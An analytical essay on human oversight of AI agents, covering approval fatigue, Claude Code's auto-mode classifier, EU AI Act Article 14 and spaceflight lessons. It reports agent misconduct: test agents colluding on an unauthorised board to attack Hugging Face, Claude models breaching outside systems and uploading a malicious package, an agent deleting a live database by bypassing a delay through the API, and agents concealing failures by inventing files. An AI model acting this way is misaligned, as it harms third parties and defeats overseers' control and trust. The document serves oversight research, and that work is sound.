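
### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

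The most likely explanation is that people moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Newcomers approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced people let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. But experienced people may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

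Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, short enough to watch easily. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Forty-five minutes is longer than even a motivated person can monitor an uneventful process, a limit Lisanne Bainbridge put at about half an hour.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers these stops an important form of oversight, though it warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Yet according to the November documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic may have good reasons for this design, but it removes some of the oversight the company recommended in February.

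Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Roughly 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made these estimates and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably below 73%.

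People were also less involved in complex tasks. They took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). People therefore still seem to matter a great deal in this work, but "steer or contribute" is a broad category that could include anything from preventing a serious failure to suggesting a clearer variable name.

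People's attention is now scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly see a machine's selection of the agents' work.

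### Approving without reading

People accept nearly every approval prompt. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports a rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer might accept 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand is dangerous. People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

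Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

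The testers caught nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. In the expected-value comparison, the relevant d is the chance that a person catches an error that the machine has missed, which was about 0.05 here.

The testers may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a company's real database, since they had nothing of their own to lose. They also had no reason to expect an attack. Wauters (2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*) ran a browser game in which players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about a third of the commands. Players made some 409,000 decisions under time pressure and missed about one threat in three on average, and about one in eight of the obviously destructive commands.

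The game and the experiment used different people and commands, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to any one cause. But it fits the idea that people can often recognise a dangerous command when they expect one and seldom do just after approving 50 safe ones. Players could also catch every threat in the game by blocking every command. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

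Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended it to other plans. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has also replaced most approval prompts with a classifier. It reports that about 7% of chats in this mode are now interrupted.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project.

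The low rate of false blocks still makes the classifier worth having. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, then at the March rates the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. A wrong block usually leads to a single retry, so the loss from a mistaken override (L2) is tiny.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history. This is the best argument for asking the user, who knows what they meant, although asking only helps if they read the question.

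Data from real use also gives some support to auto mode. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people choose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. The experiment with the planted command is stronger evidence because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

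The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking for approval doesn't keep people safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's classifier, so the result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

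Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. But it advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That seems right if they get few enough prompts to read each one.

### Who makes the judgement calls

An alert engineer can recognise a dangerous command, but people also have to check advice and analysis, where mistakes are often harder to see. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses on decisions and gains on creative tasks. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

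This means that adding a person to check a better system may lower its accuracy, as a mistaken override does in the expected-value comparison. Wilson and colleagues take it to mean that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't quite follow, because the pair's results can improve and still fall short of a very good AI working alone.

Some choices have no single right answer, and people may not notice that an agent has made them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate whether an advice service made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending it. They faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour. The agent made the best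 honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know that it had an assigned preference.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst who had already taken a side was 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

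The agent influenced the final recommendation mostly indirectly. Its assigned preference about the recommendation itself shifted the analysts' recommendations by only 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who kept the final decision could therefore still have let the agent determine it through the earlier choices of method.

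KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration gives less protection against selective analysis, but selective analysis is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the four choices. Following the agent was not an error, because both options were sound. Using the agent also seems to have prevented errors. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that wanted a competent analysis would do well to use the agent. But a thousand organisations using the same model could all make the same questionable choice and mistake this for independent agreement.

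Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the same trial and treats it as a problem for human oversight. According to IT之家, one remedy the researchers suggest is for agents to ask for the user's view first or present the best arguments on both sides.

Expertise helps some people resist delegating too much to an agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) studied 20 professionals who used an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The sample is small, but the result shows why the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of supervision.

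People may also fail to notice when an adviser is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. AIs with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet more than three-quarters of their users called them helpful. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that users would have caught a problem.

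### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

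Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

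OpenAI expected its agents to be isolated, and Anthropic expected its test to be cut off from the outside world, but neither was. Anthropic's instructions made things worse by giving the models a reason to think that nothing they attacked was real. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic's March article had listed four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instructions, or a goal of its own. The September incidents look mostly like a mixture of too much initiative and honest mistakes. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so a person who checked the models' records in time would probably have found them useful.

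Approving actions one at a time would have been a poor defence against the OpenAI incident, because a message on a board may look harmless to someone supervising one agent. Only someone watching the whole group could see hundreds of agents working together. For tests like these, people need to check beforehand that the boundary exists, and something other than the agents has to detect traffic that crosses it.

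### A staged handover in Utah

People can also hand over authority in stages as they collect evidence. A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | What the doctor does | If the AI makes a mistake |
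|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | The doctor can stop it before the patient gets the drug |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | The doctor can correct it after the prescription has gone out |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The doctor may never see it |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. This limit matters at least as much as the doctor's review because it still applies in the last stage. It also makes mistakes less serious, since a patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it.

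The numbers of patients are modest, so even if the doctor found no errors among the first 100, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may well be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug prescribed to millions that could kill one in every hundred patients who were wrongly given it.

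Those limits also assume the doctor would have noticed every error. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully, as the coding testers did. The pilot would produce better evidence if somebody occasionally slipped an unsuitable fictional case into the doctor's queue and recorded whether the doctor caught it.

### Article 14 and approval in name only

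The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
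- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

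Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires most of what makes an override useful, without requiring a person to approve every action. Its requirement about automation bias is probably the weakest, because training and instructions have not prevented that bias in pilots. A stop button is also of limited use to someone who sees a loan decision only after the applicant has received it.

Human approval is needed both to catch errors and to make someone accountable for the outcome. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk matters by itself, require supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to a person when the risk is high. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that scientists who delegate a task to an agent remain responsible for how the work gets done.

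An organisation can appoint a human overseer mainly to take the blame. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe. They quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person, even one who changes nothing, may leave the people affected with less protection.

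Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company benefits from this position, but its experiment supports the argument. Regulators would still need a way to tell effective supervisors from nominal ones, and Wilson and colleagues propose studying how often people override a system rather than accept its output. The override rate is informative only if regulators also know how many errors people had a chance to catch. An employer can plant a few harmless test errors, as Anthropic's researchers did, and count how many its supervisors approve.

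## What spaceflight practice can and cannot show about AI agents

An employer who plants test errors learns how often its supervisors catch them, but not how to arrange the work so that supervisors catch more. Spaceflight engineers have worked on that problem since 1961. Five of their practices have fairly close equivalents for AI agents, and an accident in April 2026 is a good test of several.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent found mismatched credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that nobody had to confirm the deletion. PocketOS was down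 for more than 30 hours, and rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records. Railway recovered the data two days later.

### An override needs an independent alternative

Mercury's astronauts could steer through a mechanical linkage if the electronics failed. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents are a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent and a data backup that the agent can't access.

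PocketOS had backups, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that they were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway documents this limitation. Gordon Cooper's standby inverter had failed for a similar reason, because it was connected to the same short circuit as the main one. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters and may have used them to recover the data.

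This practice is easier to follow with software than on a spacecraft. An extra copy of a database adds no weight, and most agents can stop for an hour without harming anyone, whereas a lander halfway down to the Moon can't. (Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving customer records from one database to another.)

It is harder to keep people who can do the work without the machine. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. In their numerical illustration, while the checker works, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the least informative one. But with the best checker, it stops paying for routine practice. It then detects only 21.5% of errors when that checker first fails, compared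 with 75.0% when the least informative checker first fails.

These figures come from a model, but some real-world evidence shows the same pattern. After several medical centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found them in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. A company that expects its engineers to take over from an agent could set a similar minimum for practice.

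### The person needs enough information and time

An override can do harm when a person has authority but the wrong information. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

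For an agent, the equivalent of a good instrument is an approval prompt that shows what an action will affect. A request to delete a volume identified only by a long serial number is nearly useless to a busy engineer. A prompt showing that the volume holds live bookings and their only backups would help far more.

People also need to check that information against a source other than the agent's own report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. But a plan to fix mismatched credentials would not have warned anyone that the agent would delete a database.

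Designers can often give people more time, which is rarely possible in a spacecraft. People who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the agent bypassed the delay by using the API. Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API a few days later, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) records. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to veto it, but with a two-day delay somebody would probably have noticed the missing database in time to undo the deletion.

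### The machine acts first when people are too slow

A spacecraft starts some launch aborts without the crew's approval, and an F-16 can automatically pull out of a dive. The equivalent for an agent is an automatic check that blocks a dangerous action before it takes effect.

Hobbs and Li describe a general design for this, called run time assurance. A simple program, whose workings engineers fully understand, checks the output of a complicated controller and changes any command that would break a safety limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to simulated satellites controlled by neural networks, where it enforced 14 limits on things like movement, power and temperature.

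Railway has a simple rule of this sort. One of its commands for deleting files will not run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it. The rule is useful, but it does not block other ways to delete the files.

The comparison is weaker when the right action depends on what somebody wants. A computer can calculate when an F-16 will hit the ground, and it is safe to assume that the pilot wants to avoid that. But customers sometimes want to delete a database, and Claude Code's classifier mostly erred by misjudging what users had agreed to. Fixed limits therefore work best for actions that an agent should never take alone. Other actions need a person or a system to judge what the user meant.

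Hobbs and colleagues also found that neural-network controllers trained with a safety layer came to depend on it to take over in risky situations, unless the training penalised them whenever the layer intervened. Developers who train coding agents behind a safety check may need to watch for the same dependence.

### Choosing among the machine's options is not full control

NASA doesn't count choosing among landing sites the computer offers as manual control. AI agents often offer similar choices. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

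A user can normally reject all the options and type a different instruction, so they have more control than an astronaut choosing from a fixed menu. In practice they may not use that control, just as the analysts mostly adopted their agent's preferred methods. The options may also share a mistake. If an agent wrongly concludes that a website is slow because of its database, it could offer three good ways to speed up the database, none of which would fix the problem.

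In the satellite project, the operator chooses among neural networks trained before the mission and sets their safety limits. If none performs acceptably, the operator can send scripted commands that override autonomous control. Those commands come closest to manual control in NASA's sense. For a coding agent, the equivalent is an engineer who can edit the code directly. Liu and Xu add that the person's decision must take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI's diagnosis, the system must let the doctor correct it and then use the correction.

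For everyday tasks, it is often enough for the agent to offer a few options. Someone choosing a restaurant can judge three suggestions without having searched for them. When more is at stake, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's, which gives the agent less influence over how they frame the decision.

### Authority grows after a relevant record of performance

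NASA accepted less manual control on Crew Dragon partly because the cargo version had flown for years. No spacecraft will make 2,000 flights before it carries people, but an agent can build a record much faster. After 2,000 independent actions without an error, the agent's owner could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below about 0.15%.

Agents' records can also show improvement. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is a good reason to let the agent do more, although staff may have intervened less partly because they had become used to the agent.

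It is hard to tell which records are relevant to granting an agent authority. Thousands of correct searches are little evidence that an agent should be able to delete anything. A developer may replace the underlying model within months, whereas a spacecraft's design usually changes slowly between flights. Agents also face attackers, who may write web pages to trick them, while the boulders that threaten a Moon lander are natural hazards. A company should therefore grant authority to a particular model for a particular task with particular access, and check again when any of these changes.

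### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference between spaceflight and AI agents is the number of machines per person. In *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation, Vera (2025) counts about 70 flight controllers supporting the International Space Station over three daily shifts. One person may supervise hundreds of AI agents. With 300 agents, a supervisor has 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Human authority is still needed, but its form changes. The supervisor can't follow every agent's work, but can limit what the agents can reach, decide on the few dangerous actions and investigate alarms.

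Agents may also be copies of one model, so a second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes, as a spacecraft's duplicate computers can. This strengthens the case for a check by a human, or at least by something other than another copy. Hobbs and Li warn that redundancy may not be the best protection for AI, because AI can fail in unusual ways. Vera observes that people and AI "succeed and fail in different ways", which is a good reason to use both. A person who reads only the model's summary loses much of that advantage.

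Other differences weaken the case for human review. A stuck thruster makes a spacecraft roll, but an agent's wrong answer may look like a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. An agent can also misreport what a tool returned, so its whole account seems consistent. These differences lower a person's chance of catching an error (d in the expected-value comparison). People can recover some of that chance by checking evidence the agent didn't write, such as a count of the customer records before and after a change.

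Review is worth even less when the agent is better at the task than its supervisor, because more of the supervisor's corrections will be mistakes. But skill at a task doesn't settle whether anyone should do it. An agent may know the fastest way to delete old records without knowing that a court has ordered the company to keep them.

The person supervising an agent may also escape the harm it does. An astronaut who makes a bad decision may die from it, but at PocketOS much of the harm fell on rental firms that had no say in what the agent could access. This difference mainly affects who should hold authority. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. A provider such as Railway can also protect its customers' customers by building in a delay.

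Finally, an agent may act against its supervision. The 737 MAX's software counteracted its pilots' inputs, but it could not learn what they failed to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting sources. They also explain that training could make this worse if developers treat approval as success and tired users approve whatever reads well, because it would then reward reports that are easy to approve, whether or not the work is good.

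This strengthens the case for human authority but makes it harder to exercise that authority by relying on the agent's own reports. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Agents broke into real systems during tests later that year, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it disclosed. Whatever the cause of such behaviour, people need controls that the agent's arguments can't influence. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a command. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the explanations and the results from tools did worse on cases of overreach.

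### A worked example: the database agent

A hypothetical agent takes 2,000 database actions a week, 100 of them irreversible, and gets 1 in 500 wrong, or four a week. If errors are equally common among reversible and irreversible actions, an average of 0.2 errors a week are irreversible and 3.8 are reversible.

The company could have someone approve every action. That person sees 1,996 correct actions for every four wrong ones, gets bored, and catches 30% of the errors. The company could instead have that person review only the 100 irreversible actions, with enough time to catch 80% of the errors among them.

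| Errors per week | Approve all 2,000 | Review only the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible errors stopped | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Irreversible errors that get through | 0.14, or one every 7 weeks | 0.04, or one every 25 weeks |
| Reversible errors stopped | 1.14 | 0 |
| Reversible errors that get through | 2.66 | 3.8 |

Reviewing everything stops 1.2 errors a week, compared with 0.16 for reviewing only the 100. Reviewing only the 100 is still better if an irreversible error does more than about 11 times as much harm as a reversible one. Deleting a customer database may well do thousands of times as much harm as a wrong entry that somebody corrects the same day.

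The time per action helps explain the higher catch rate. Approving 2,000 actions at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours, while spending five minutes on each of the 100 takes just over eight. Even so, 80% may be optimistic, because this work is dull too, with a real error appearing only once every five weeks. The company would need to plant test errors to measure the actual catch rate.

Somebody still has to find the 3.8 reversible errors each week, through automated tests or customers' complaints, and then undo them. These errors can become irreversible if nobody finds them soon enough. A wrong price, for example, is much harder to correct after the company has sent out a week of invoices.

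A delay like Railway's would help. Suppose it made 75 of the 100 irreversible actions reversible for 48 hours, and the company found two-thirds of the remaining errors among them in time. If the reviewer still checked all 100, permanent errors would fall from 0.04 a week to 0.02, or one every 50 weeks. The company would also need an accurate list of its irreversible actions. At Railway, a deletion that could be undone if made through the website was permanent if made through the API.

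### Whether to allow full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

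The scope of such a ban depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The 2025 paper mainly defines it as being able to write and run one's own code "beyond predefined constraints". But its table of autonomy levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. The main definition is more useful, because an agent that writes code inside firm limits on access is much less dangerous than one that can remove those limits. Under that definition, the ban would still allow agents to work for hours without approval, and the paper supports semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

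*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents did better with a person involved than alone. It adds that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it. The benefit of involving a person may not last as agents improve, since people paired with a stronger AI tend to do worse than the AI alone.

Others expect human checks to lose value as systems improve. Some think better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably does what people intend, will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce such alignment, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. This is a strong objection to measuring success by approval, but a weaker one to systems whose results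 developers can check independently, such as those writing code that has to pass thorough tests.

Gan and Gan's model supports part of the case for fewer human checks. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker loses most of its human skill, yet it would still detect more errors overall unless the checker was unavailable about a fifth of the time. But a good overall detection rate can hide a disastrous failure. If the checker fails during a cyberattack, the organisation will have to rely on reviewers who have lost most of their skill, when it needs them most. Gan and Gan therefore treat detecting a minimum share of errors during a failure as a separate goal from minimising expected cost. In their illustration, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker.

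### Elish's moral crumple zone

Companies may also keep a person in charge for a worse reason, which is to have someone to blame when the automated system fails. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

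Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators did make it much worse, but they were responding to misleading instruments in a plant whose managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

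Approval prompts could easily put users of AI agents in the same position. If a user approves a destructive command, the approval is recorded under that user's name, while the decisions that made a careless click likely are harder to see. Nobody at PocketOS had approved the deletion, so Crane could point to the surrounding systems, including access tokens that let the agent reach far beyond its task. If he had clicked through a prompt at the end of a long day, many people would probably have blamed him, even though the tokens and backups would have been just as badly set up.

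Elish's argument doesn't apply to every mistake. It is fair to hold someone responsible for ignoring a warning if they had clear information, enough time and a working override. But an employer that knows its reviewers catch only 5% of dangerous commands after a long run of prompts has chosen to let the other 95% through, and should not blame the reviewer on duty.
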